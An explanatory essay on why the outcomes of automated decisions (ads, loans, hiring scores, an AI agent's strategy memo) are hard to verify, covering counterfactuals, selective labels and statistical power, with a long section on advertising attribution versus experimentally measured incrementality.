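# Automated decision systems whose outcomes cannot be verified

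## Five reasons why an outcome cannot be verified

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about cases, such as whom to show an advertisement, lend to or invite to an interview. Some organisations buy and use such systems although nobody can readily tell whether the decisions were right. The definition depends little on the technique. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI, including systems that leave the final decision to a human. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as résumé screening, scored video interviews and the targeting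 of job advertisements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that people use to "materially influence" a consequential decision.

The outcome of a decision is the real-world result the decision was meant to bring about or predict. An advertiser shows an ad to bring about a sale, while a lender computes a credit score to predict repayment. Ground truth is only the answer against which someone scores a system's output. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers usually take it from whatever labels their datasets already contain. For example, an employer that wants to predict job performance uses the manager reviews it has on file as ground truth. A hiring system can then match the reviews closely while the employer still does not know whether it hired the right people.

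### Two possible results and one observation

Statisticians write Y(1) for the result of a case that receives a decision (the ad appears, the bank grants the loan) and Y(0) for the result of the same case without it. The effect of the decision on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose a man sees an ad for shoes and buys a pair, so Y(1) = 1. If he would have bought them anyway, Y(0) = 1 and the ad had no effect. If he would not have, Y(0) = 0 and the ad caused the sale. The shop records the same sale in both cases, so its records cannot be used to tell them apart.

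Nobody can observe the outcomes of two alternative treatments for the same unit at the same time, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a fourth grader spends the year on either the new arithmetic programme or the standard one, the test in June measures the result of only that programme. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live another four years under the standard treatment but only one year with a new surgery. A doctor who gives her the standard treatment never learns how long she would have lived with the surgery. At least half of the data needed to compute individual effects is always missing.

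Holland described two ways around the problem. One relies on sameness. A person who flicks a light switch on and off assumes that nothing else in the room has changed in between, and so treats two moments as one case. That works for laboratory equipment and badly for shoppers or patients. The other way gives up on the single case and estimates an average over many, which requires care about who ends up in which group. Say 1,000 people who searched for shoes see the ad and 80 of them buy, while 20 buy among 1,000 people who did not see it. The difference is six percentage points. But if 70 of the searchers would have bought without any ad, the ad raised their purchases by one point, and the other five come from the choice of audience:

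observed difference = average effect on those who saw the ad + (their average Y(0) − the average Y(0) of those who did not)

A randomized experiment assigns cases by chance to receive the treatment or not. People who were about to buy anyway therefore make up the same share of each group, apart from random variation, and the difference between the groups' average results estimates the average effect. Advertisers call the group they deliberately leave untreated a holdout. The method works only if one person's treatment doesn't alter another person's result and somebody can still measure the result. If effects vary widely across people, Holland noted, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

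### The obstacles

When the owner of a system wants its decisions to cause something, verifying that they did requires comparing what happened in a case with what would have happened in the same case under a different decision. The second outcome, called the counterfactual, is missing for every case, including those that turned out well.

A lender has a different difficulty because it needs to know only Y(1), whether an applicant would repay if granted the loan. It observes this for borrowers but never for the applicants it refuses, who have no loan to repay. Machine-learning researchers call such data selective labels. The older medical term is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirmed only in patients they selected for a definitive test.

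*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered under continued treatment, mostly because doctors withdrew or limited life support, or because something like organ failure intervened. Earlier studies often counted such deaths as failures to recover, and the resulting models largely learned to predict when physicians tend to stop treatment. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient, which they treat as evidence of what experts believe, not as ground truth. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the others, so a model's good results on known outcomes are weak evidence that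 its predictions for the remaining patients are accurate.

Some outcomes can eventually be observed, but too late to correct the system that produced the decision. A bank that grants a 30-year mortgage in 2026 may have to wait until 2056 for the full repayment record, and by then it will have replaced the scoring model several times.

Other effects are hidden by random variation. If 2% of customers buy in a given week, the purchase rates of two groups of 10,000 will typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points by chance alone. An ad that lifts purchases from 2.0% to 2.1% may well repay its cost, but an experiment of this size could not distinguish it from a useless one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports, as folklore, that treatment effects in social domains are often "noisy zeroes". An average effect near zero may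 mean that a programme does nothing, or that it helps some people and harms others.

The last obstacle is the lack of an agreed standard of correctness, which remains a problem even when all the facts are known. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as good job performance, good care or a good strategy. The cardiac experts' disagreement was different because they were guessing at a fact they could not observe, namely whether the patient would have woken up.

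The closest published taxonomy, by Guerdan and colleagues, lists five sources of bias in labels. Three correspond to obstacles above: measurement error to the missing standard, intervention effects to the unseen counterfactual, and selective labels to the hidden outcome. The other two, selection bias and confounding, explain why observed cases mislead about unobserved ones. The list concerns whether a label means what its user thinks it means, so it omits delay and noise, which also matter to a buyer who wants to know whether a product works.

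### Five cases

These obstacles can occur in any combination. The table shows how they apply to five decisions. The last is made by an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

| Case | Counterfactual unseen | Decision hides the outcome | Outcome late | Effect lost in noise | No agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad campaign | Yes: would the buyer have bought anyway? | No: the shop records sales to everyone | Sometimes, for ads that build a brand | Often | No: a sale is a sale |
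| Loan refusal | Yes: would the applicant have repaid? | Yes | Yes: a loan would have run for years | Seldom: lenders have many cases | No: the contract defines default |
| 30-year mortgage, granted | Only for the question whether the loan helped the borrower | No | Yes: up to 30 years | Sometimes: defaults are rare | No |
| Hiring score | Yes: how would another candidate have done? | Yes, for everyone rejected | Yes: months or years | Often: most employers hire few people | Yes |
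| Strategy memo by an AI agent | Yes: the firm follows one strategy | Yes, for the options it drops | Yes | Yes: one firm, one result | Yes |

Removing one obstacle leaves the others in place. An advertiser that randomizes gets the comparison it was missing, but the effect may still be too small to detect. An employer could hire some low-scoring candidates at random to see the outcomes that rejection normally hides, but it would still judge those people by their managers' reviews. The memo is the hardest case in the table because all five obstacles apply to it, so removing any one of them would help little.

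### Unverifiable and unverified

Some outcomes cannot be verified because they are impossible to observe, and others because nobody has measured them. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction for outcomes that are replaced by a proxy, an available measure used in their place. They give true criminal behaviour as an example of a fundamentally unobservable outcome, since the police record only arrests. Other outcomes, such as patients' health needs, could be assessed in detail, but practical barriers prevent it.

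The cases in the table differ in what it would take to observe the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, and would lose money on those who defaulted. An advertiser with a holdout group gives up some sales. Sometimes existing decisions already provide some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that officials differ. A defendant whom one judge detains might have been released by another, so the lenient judge's cases contain outcomes that the strict judge's cases lack. This approach provides no information about people whom every judge would detain. Observing the missing outcomes for the cardiac patients would require continuing life support for all of them, whatever the prognosis and the family's wishes, and no hospital would run that experiment.

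No amount of spending can reveal what would have happened in a single past case if the decision had been different. If a lender refused an applicant last March, for example, it cannot find out whether that applicant would have repaid the loan. Most of what buyers want to know, however, is how a system performs on average over future cases, which usually could be verified but has not been.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

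Even when the outcome of a single decision is visible, it does not show whether the decision was sound. Suppose a lender approves an applicant whose true default risk is 2%, and the applicant defaults. The lender made a sound decision and had bad luck. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes the general point that outcomes depend on how uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker does not control, so a record of outcomes is a fair test of decisions only under strong assumptions about incentives and information.

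Luck matters less when outcomes are averaged over many decisions. If the score is accurate, about 20 of 1,000 such loans should default. Sixty defaults would be strong evidence against the score, unless a recession had hit all the borrowers at once. Luck can't be averaged out this way for a single merger or strategy.

Helzner's own method does not use outcomes. In his illustration, language models choose among insurance claims. He had no existing answer key, and he would have had to build one by asking experts, so the key would have depended on which experts he asked. He therefore measures how closely a model's choices respond to probabilities and stakes in the way expected-utility theory requires. The weakness of this test is that a decision maker with false beliefs can still be perfectly consistent.

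### Swapping the system for a lottery

Suppose somebody secretly replaces an automated decision system with a random rule that ignores its inputs but produces the same number of ads, the same approval rate and the same spread of scores. Which of the owner's records would reveal the swap?

If an automated decision system stopped using its inputs, anyone who checked its logs of inputs and outputs could find out. Its scores would no longer vary with income or experience, and the same application submitted twice could get two different answers. California's employment rules require employers to keep automated-decision data for four years, so many hiring systems there should have such logs. But this check can establish only that a system uses its inputs, so a system that reliably picked the wrong people would also pass.

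Outcome records are more informative, but they differ sharply from case to case. If a lottery replaced a lender's system, its borrowers would be a random draw from all applicants and missed payments would climb. With ordinary consumer loans, the lender would notice within a year or two. With mortgages, some borrowers would fall behind early, but the full cost would take far longer to appear. The lender would also gain repayment data on people it used to refuse. The advertiser's records could be misleading. If the old system aimed ads at people who were about to buy anyway, a lottery would reduce the number of sales that follow an ad, and the campaign would look worse even if the ads caused just as many sales as before.

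Whether anyone could detect that a hiring score had been replaced with a lottery depends on whether recruiters heed the score. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which caseworkers had access to software that recommended programmes for jobseekers and largely ignored it. Replacing that software with a lottery would have changed almost nothing, however good the software was. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, defines a measure of this called algorithmic sensitivity, which is the effect on decisions about the same applicant of showing a more favourable prediction instead of a less favourable one. Where it is near zero, neither decisions nor outcomes can reveal the swap. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) discusses a mild, open version of this swap in court, an experiment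 in which a single judge saw a risk score in even-numbered cases and none in odd-numbered ones. The paper objects that people tend to keep to one policy across cases, so a judge who sees scores half the time may not behave like a judge who always sees them.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the opposite thought experiment, the Oracle Test, in which we imagine a system that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what worries remain. For the hiring score, one worry is that managers' reviews may not measure performance. The Oracle Test checks whether the records are evidence of the right thing, whereas the lottery checks whether they contain any evidence of quality.

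A strategy memo is hard to verify, whether by reading it or by observing the firm's later results. Readers would notice immediately if it got the firm's name or revenue wrong, but they might not notice if it described the firm accurately and gave fluent reasons for a recommendation chosen at random. The firm's later results would be a single figure with many other causes, and the directors would have no second firm on which to test the alternative advice.

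## Advertising attribution and the sales that ads cause

Online advertisers have records of who saw an ad, who clicked on it and who later bought something, but these records don't show what people would have bought without the ad. Advertisers would like to know incrementality, which is the sales that the advertising caused. Most rely instead on attribution, which is any rule that gives ads credit for the sales that followed them.

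### Rules for giving credit

Suppose a woman sees a video ad for boots on Monday and clicks an Instagram ad for them on Wednesday. On Friday she searches for the brand's name, clicks the ad above the search results and buys a $60 pair. Last-click attribution gives the whole $60 to the search ad. A multi-touch rule divides it among the three ads, for instance $20 each. View-through attribution credits an ad that the customer saw but didn't click if she buys within a set period afterward, so the company that sold the video ad may also claim the same $60. In data-driven attribution, a model estimates each ad's share from data on many customers' interactions with ads.

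All of these rules divide up a sale that has already happened. They don't show whether the woman would have bought the boots if one of the ads had been missing. *Demystifying Incrementality in Commerce Media* (2025), a leaflet from the trade associations IAB (the Interactive Advertising Bureau) and IAB Europe, puts attribution first in its list of what incrementality is not. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, takes much the same view of fixed rules. A ranking of methods that Meta presented, in *Foundations of Incrementality* (MacIntyre, 2024), puts rule-based multi-touch attribution in the bottom class, alongside counting clicks and asking experts.

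The error can be very large in retargeting, or advertising to people who have already visited the shop's website. Say 10,000 such people see an ad and 400 of them buy. In a holdout of another 10,000, 380 buy. Each sale brings in $50 and the ads cost $2,000.

| Method | Sales counted | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 400 | $20,000 | $10.00 |
| Incrementality | 400 − 380 = 20 | $1,000 | $0.50 |

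The shop's report shows revenue of ten times the ad spending, but the campaign lost $1,000 even before the cost of the goods. The two counts here represent long-run averages, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 sales in groups this small. In *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define the "cannibalization rate" as the share of credited results that the ads did not cause. For the shop, it is 1 − 20/400, or 95%. Li and colleagues work at TikTok and studied ads that the company bought to gain new users. Across several national markets, paid ads were consistently credited with more new users than experiments showed they had brought in.

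### Why ads reach people who were about to buy

When an advertiser asks Facebook for sales, Facebook shows the ad to people it expects to buy. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) explain in *Close Enough?* that each opportunity to show a user an ad is auctioned. Facebook ranks the competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality. It updates the estimated probability throughout the campaign. In the notation of the previous section, the auction uses a forecast of Y(1), the result with the ad, whereas the advertiser's profit depends on Y(1) − Y(0). A man who already has the advertised shoes in his online basket has a very high Y(1), so Facebook is likely to show him the ad.

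Browsing habits add to the bias, because people who spend a lot of time online see more ads and also buy more online, whether or not the ads affect them. In search advertising, timing also adds to the bias, because the ad appears when somebody is already looking for the product.

It takes very little of this to ruin a comparison. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, work through a case with typical figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo. Over two weeks, customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $75. A campaign that costs 14 cents a person and raises sales by 5%, or 35 cents, earns a healthy 25% return at a gross margin of one half. The share of the variation in spending that such a campaign explains is

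R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054

If a difference in browsing habits between people who see the ad and people who don't explains just 0.01% of the variation in sales, it creates a spurious gap of $1.50 per person. This is more than four times the ad's real effect, and no ordinary check of a statistical model's fit would detect it.

### The eBay experiments

In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine. It kept buying them on Google, and could use its Google traffic to adjust for seasonal changes. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, found no measurable short-term benefit from these brand ads. About 99.5% of the lost ad clicks were replaced by clicks on the free link to eBay's site in the ordinary search results. Last-click attribution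 had been crediting the ads with the purchases of everyone who clicked them.

Ads have a better chance of causing sales when the search does not mention eBay, because somebody who types "used guitar" might well end up in another shop. For these searches, eBay switched off its Google ads for 60 days in roughly 30% of American media markets and compared sales there with sales in markets where the ads continued. The estimated return on the spending was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. A return of −100% means that the ads brought in nothing, so the interval includes both complete waste and nearly breaking even, but narrowly excludes a short-term profit. Conventional regressions, even with controls for region and season, had given estimates above 1,600%.

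The ads did increase purchases by new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases hardly changed. A campaign that reached only newcomers might have paid for itself. The result for brand-name searches in particular may not apply to a small shop. Almost anyone who types "ebay" will find eBay anyway, while a little-known firm could lose visitors to a rival that buys ads on the firm's name.

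eBay's test of the non-brand ads was a geographic experiment. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining incrementality*, traces the general framework to a 2011 Google paper by Vaver and Koehler. The advertiser divides a country into regions that do not overlap, assigns them at random to two groups, changes its spending in one group and compares total sales. Nobody has to follow individual customers from ad to purchase, so the method also captures sales in physical shops, and it kept working when phone makers and browsers restricted tracking. Its main weakness is people who see the ad in one region and buy in another. To limit this, Google draws its own regions with a clustering algorithm.

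Comparing regions can show how many sales ads cause only if the advertising stays unchanged in some of them. PPC Land's *IAB unveils incrementality framework for commerce media budgets* describes Amazon's month-long worldwide withdrawal from Google Shopping in July 2025 as a large incrementality test. But if Amazon really stopped everywhere at once, it could only compare its sales before and after, and it could not distinguish the effect of the ads from that of a change in prices or in the season.

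### Lift tests and ghost ads

Platforms can also randomize individual people. The difficulty is to work out who in the control group would have seen the ad. An old solution is to show the control group a charity's ad instead, but then somebody has to pay for ads that sell nothing. Facebook's Conversion Lift, as Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer describe it, avoids this:

1. Facebook randomly assigns everyone in the advertiser's target audience to a test group or a control group.
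2. The ad enters the auctions for both groups in the usual way.
3. When it wins an auction for somebody in the control group, Facebook withholds it and shows the runner-up, which is the ad that person would have seen if the campaign did not exist.
4. A small piece of code on the advertiser's website reports purchases back to Facebook.
5. Facebook compares purchases between the groups, counting everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not they saw it.

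Facebook's selection of likely buyers no longer distorts the result, because it selects them in the same way for both groups. Step 5 dilutes the measured effect, because some people in the test group never see the ad. Suppose 2.077% of the test group and 2% of the control group buy, and 77% of the test group saw the ad. If the campaign had no effect on people who didn't see the ad, its effect on those who did is the difference of 0.077 percentage points divided by 0.77, or 0.1 points. Advertisers usually state the result as lift, the extra purchases as a percentage of those the same people would have made without the ad. For the retargeting shop, the lift is 20/380, or about 5%.

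Google uses ghost ads, which Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer described in a 2015 working paper. When the ad would have appeared to someone in the control group, the system shows another ad and records the missed one as a "ghost". In a later version, a simulated auction predicts who in the control group would have seen the ad, and Google compares those people with the people in the test group who did see it. Leaving out everyone else reduces the dilution of the ad's measured effect.

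A lift test gives only the average effect of one campaign on one platform during one period, so it doesn't show what the same ads would do on television or next year.

### What statistical adjustment recovers

Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) noted in a presentation for the US Federal Trade Commission that many firms avoided such experiments because they were expensive or technically difficult, or because statistical methods seemed to make them unnecessary. Facebook's lift tests allowed researchers to check whether statistical methods could replace experiments. A researcher can set aside the control group, estimate the effect from the remaining data as an ordinary advertiser would, and compare the estimate with the experiment's result.

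*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), first published in 2019, compared statistical estimates of ad effects with the results of 15 American experiments covering about 500 million user records. The statistical methods generally overestimated the effect of the ads. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three across all methods.

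The fifteen experiments might have been unrepresentative, and better methods had since become available. To address both concerns, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer studied 663 large experiments from late 2019 and early 2020, chosen to represent the big tests that advertisers run on Facebook in the United States. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included about 7.4 million people. The data covered more than 5,000 characteristics of each person, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own forecast of whether the person would buy.

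They tried two methods. Propensity score matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, sorts people into 100 bands by that chance, and, within each band, compares those who saw the ad with those who did not. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, and combines them so that errors in either distort the estimated effect less. The table gives the median lift for three kinds of result, which marketers describe as stages of a funnel.

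| Stage | Example | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | Adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower | Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The experiments found that many of the ads had an effect. About 60% of the lower-stage results were statistically distinguishable from zero, and nearly all of the clear effects at any stage were positive. But an advertiser who relied on the better method would typically have estimated an effect several times too large.

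The advertiser also could not correct the estimates by dividing them all by five, because the errors varied too much. Among lower-stage results where the experiments found large effects, the median lift was 60% and the median estimate from double machine learning was 63%, but the middle half of those estimates ran from about −1% to 182%. The adjustment usually brought the estimate closer to the truth than a raw comparison of people who had and had not seen the ad, but in roughly a fifth of cases it moved the estimate further away.

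### Why 5,000 characteristics were not enough

Adjustment works only if the data include everything that influences both who sees the ad and who buys. Most of the 5,000 characteristics describe people as they were on the Sunday before the campaign began, but Facebook chooses who sees an ad much later, at every auction. For the study, it recorded its forecast of each person's behaviour only once, when that person was first considered in an auction, although the delivery system kept revising the forecast. Someone who starts looking for a sofa on the tenth day of a campaign becomes a better prospect, but a profile saved before the campaign doesn't include that change.

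To model the selection properly, a platform would need to store, for every opportunity to show an ad, the factors that determined whether the ad entered the auction, won it, and appeared on the screen. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and they doubt that any company could justify the expense of storing them all. They therefore call the bias more of a data problem than a model problem. A 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, which they discuss, offers some evidence for this. It used detailed records from its author's own bidding system and recovered the experimental result. The bias is not inevitable, but few advertisers have such records.

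The errors were largest for campaigns aimed mainly at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and smaller for those that looked for new customers. This fits the retargeting example, in which 380 of the 400 buyers would have bought without the ad. When few people would buy without the ad, selection biases the estimate less. The sample consists of large advertisers that chose to run experiments, so the exact numbers may differ for smaller ones, but smaller firms would also have less data to correct the bias.

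### Sales that attribution misses

Attribution can also give ads too little credit. In the shop example, there were 400 sales among people who saw the ad and 380 in the holdout, so the campaign caused 20 sales. If only five of the 400 sales followed a click on the ad, a last-click report credits the campaign with five sales, a quarter of the number it caused. A view-through report credits the same campaign with all 400, twenty times the number it caused.

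Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which online ads increased sales in physical shops, which click-based reports leave out. They also found that display ads, such as banners on web pages, can lead people to search for the advertised brand. If those people then click a search ad and buy, last-click attribution credits the sale to the search ad, even though the display ad helped to start it. A firm that follows its reports will then move money from display ads to search ads.

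These omissions may be large. According to Rijo, the measurement firm Measured reported in May 2026 that platforms' own reports can understate the incremental value of YouTube and of Demand Gen, a Google ad product, by as much as a factor of four. The mechanism is well supported, but Measured sells measurement and benefits when advertisers distrust the standard reports, so its figure deserves less weight than the Facebook experiments.

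Li and colleagues at TikTok encountered both kinds of error. Their system uses occasional experiments to correct the daily attribution figures, and after TikTok adjusted its budgets to match the corrected figures, the cannibalization rate fell by about 15 percentage points. The budget change had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. Sometimes the measured lift exceeded the credited sign-ups, which made the cannibalization rate negative. The researchers treat negative values as a warning of missing data or of sign-ups that arrived by another route, but their system passes down to individual campaigns only the corrections that reduce credit, so a campaign that received too little credit stays under-credited.

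### When two ads reach different people

Platforms offer A/B tests to advertisers who want to know which of two ads works better. Suppose a bootmaker tests a picture of a mountain against a picture of a city street. Meta randomly divides the audience into two halves and makes one ad available to each. Within each half, however, the delivery system aims the ad at the people most likely to respond to it. The mountain picture may go mostly to older men who hike and the street picture mostly to young women in cities. If the mountain picture sells more boots, the reason may be the picture itself or the people who saw it.

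Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common this is by comparing the groups in 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 lift tests on 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary characteristics, such as age and gender, and the other 72 were the numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarize a person's behaviour. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, the study's threshold for a meaningful difference, compared with 0.16% in the lift tests, which is about what chance would produce.

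Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time, and they present the divergence as deliberate. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad through the same delivery system learns how it will perform with the audience the system chooses, including hikers. That is a fair defence for a firm choosing between two finished campaigns, but it does not help a firm that wants to learn whether showing mountains sells boots, or a psychologist who uses the tool to study persuasion.

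Burtch and colleagues also looked for settings that reduce the problem. The differences shrank considerably when both ads had the same objective, audience, budget, bidding strategy and placement. They disappeared under the strictest version of these settings, but only three tests in the sample met it. Seventeen more tests from a two-year search and one purpose-built test gave the same result. These 21 tests are encouraging but too few to show that the settings always work, and the researchers do not claim that they do.

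A/B tests also have no group without ads and count only purchases that the platform attributes to an ad, and no setting changes this. The winning ad may be the one that reached more people who were about to buy anyway. MacIntyre's ranking puts A/B tests in the top class with holdout experiments, which is too generous if the question is how many sales the ads caused.

### Automated campaigns, measured by the seller

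Advertisers used to choose their audiences in some detail. With Advantage+, Meta's set of automated campaign products, they supply a goal, a budget, a country and some pictures and text, and Meta's system decides who sees which version, where and at what price. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), a campaign has Advantage+ status only if its budget applies to the whole campaign, its audience is open to the system's choice, and every placement is available. An advertiser who excludes even one placement at campaign level loses that status for the whole campaign. Meta's system treats most of the audience preferences an advertiser enters as suggestions.

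Advertisers have meanwhile been losing manual controls. In January 2025 Meta removed the option to exclude people by detailed interests, and it reported 22% better performance without such exclusions. In a February 2026 notice, Meta acknowledged that its new campaign structure has no equivalent of the old cap on spending on existing customers. That cap addressed the problem eBay found, which was money spent on advertising to regular customers who would have bought anyway. Advertisers may now find it harder to limit such spending, and they depend more on tests to measure it.

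When Meta launched the shopping version in 2022, it reported that the cost per purchase was 12% lower than in advertisers' usual campaigns, based on 15 A/B tests. This is weak evidence that the ads caused extra sales, because a system that got better at finding people who were about to buy would also lower the cost per attributed purchase, even if the ads caused no more purchases than before.

A lift test could settle how many sales the ads caused, but the company selling the ads usually runs that test too. Meta runs the auctions, forms the test and control groups, collects the purchase data and calculates the result. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its experimentation platform had given advertisers wrong conversion figures for about a year. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, one of whom worked at Meta, avoided the error by taking their data from an earlier point in Facebook's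 systems, which advertisers could not do. In 2025 Google changed its statistical method so that data from past campaigns help determine the result of a new test. This allows smaller tests, with a minimum spend of $5,000, but advertisers then have to trust Google's choice of past data as well as its count of purchases.

In November 2025 the two trade associations published a grading of the methods. Wakefield (2025), in *Guidelines for Incremental Measurement in Commerce Media*, introduced it for IAB Europe. Commerce media are ads sold by retailers and other firms that hold purchase data, but the methods are the same ones that advertisers use elsewhere. PPC Land's *IAB releases measurement framework for commerce media campaigns* gives the grades:

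| Kind of method | Examples | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Randomized tests, holdouts, matched regions | Strong |
| Models of the counterfactual | Synthetic control groups, propensity models | Strong to moderate |
| Econometric models | Regressions of total sales on spending in each channel | Moderate to weak |
| Hybrid proxies | Simple multi-touch attribution, incrementality reported by the platform | Weak |

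The Facebook results suggest that the second grade is too high for at least one of its examples, propensity models. Their estimates were far from the experimental results, even with better data than almost any advertiser has. The associations warn about selection bias in this group. They also ask that any causal claim be based on a credible comparison, control for other influences such as prices and seasons, and be distinguishable from random variation.

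They recommend econometric models for dividing a budget among several platforms, despite the models' lower grade, because an experiment usually covers only one platform. The grading leaves the status of a platform's own lift test unclear, since the test is a randomized experiment but the platform reports the result. An advertiser can rely less on the platform by running a geographic experiment, in which the platform only has to show ads in some regions and not in others, and the advertiser counts the sales from its own records.

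## Effects too small for an experiment to detect

A randomized experiment removes the bias that comes from showing ads to likely buyers, but chance differences between the groups can still easily exceed the ad's effect. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015; the 2013 version was titled *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*) examines 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on Yahoo ads. The median confidence interval for the return on this spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser with an estimated profit of 20% could not rule out a loss of 30% or a profit of 70%.

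### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose that N people see an ad, N others do not, and spending varies from person to person with a standard deviation of σ. The average spending of N independent people has a variance of σ²/N. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(σ²/N + σ²/N) = σ√(2/N)

The t-statistic is the difference divided by its standard error. If the ad raises average spending by Δ, the t-statistic to expect is

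t = √(N/2) × (Δ/σ)

Because t grows only with the square root of N, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

The representative retail campaign from the previous section, at $0.14 a person and a 50% margin, needs extra sales of $0.35 a person for a 25% return, against a standard deviation of $75. With two million people, half of them in each group,

t = √(1,000,000/2) × (0.35/75) ≈ 3.30

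With 200,000 people, t is only 1.04. If the advertiser requires a t of at least 1.65, which a useless ad would reach by chance 5% of the time, the larger experiment has a statistical power of about 95%, meaning it has about a 95% chance of detecting an effect that exists. The smaller experiment would miss this profitable campaign nearly three times out of four.

A significant result from the smaller experiment would also be misleading. The experiment's standard error is about 34 cents, so only an estimate above 55 cents would be significant. An advertiser who got such an estimate would calculate a return of at least 97% for a campaign that really returned 25%.

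The calculation so far covers only whether the ad had any effect. An advertiser also wants to know whether the ad made money, and the campaign needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even. The table applies the formula to harder questions, using an expected t of 3, which gives a power of 91%.

| What the advertiser wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed, both groups together |
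|---|---|---|
| Breaking even and no effect | 28 cents | 2.6 million |
| A 50% return and breaking even | 14 cents | 10 million |
| A 10% return and breaking even | 2.8 cents | 258 million |
| A 5% return and breaking even | 1.4 cents | 1 billion |

Setting a budget is harder still, because the firm needs to know what a little more advertising would add. If it raises spending from 14 cents a person to 16, the extra two cents must bring in four cents of sales to pay for themselves. An experiment would need about 127 million people to distinguish four cents of extra sales from none.

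### What the 25 experiments could distinguish

The experiments were large by ordinary standards. The median one cost $75,000, ran for 14 days and reached more than a million people. But most customers buy nothing in any two-week period and a few spend a great deal, so the standard deviation of sales was typically about ten times the mean.

Ten of the 25 experiments had an expected t-statistic above 3 for distinguishing a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return. According to the working paper, the median experiment would have to be 9 times larger to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. For a 10% return, the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger. The median experiment at the financial firms would have to be 1,241 times larger, because a person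 either opens an account and becomes a lucrative customer or brings in nothing.

The figure of 9 covers retailers and financial firms together. The individual results of the 19 retail experiments give a median of about 2.5. Many of these retailers could therefore have recognized a hugely profitable campaign with a moderately larger test, but nearly all of them would still have been unable to detect a 10% return.

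To see whether a very large experiment would solve the problem, Lewis and Rao imagine an advertiser showing a 30-second Super Bowl spot to 50 million randomly chosen viewers and withholding it from another 50 million, at a cost of $1 million. The spot costs every firm the same, but sales vary more at larger firms, so a firm can be too big to detect the ad's return. With a 50% margin, a firm with annual revenue above about $17 billion could not tell a 50% return from breaking even. The limit is $3.5 billion for a 10% return and $1.7 billion for a 5% return. Lewis and Rao estimate that a firm needs about $2.1 billion in revenue to afford the spot, so at this margin no firm could both buy it and detect a 5% return. If the ad promotes a single product, the limit applies to that product's revenue, so a carmaker can learn more from advertising one model than from advertising the whole brand.

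### Small differences between the groups

A firm's ordinary records of who saw an ad and who did not may cover far more people than any experiment. Adding people reduces random error but not the error caused by systematic differences between the two groups, so even a comparison of a billion people can give a precise estimate that is badly wrong.

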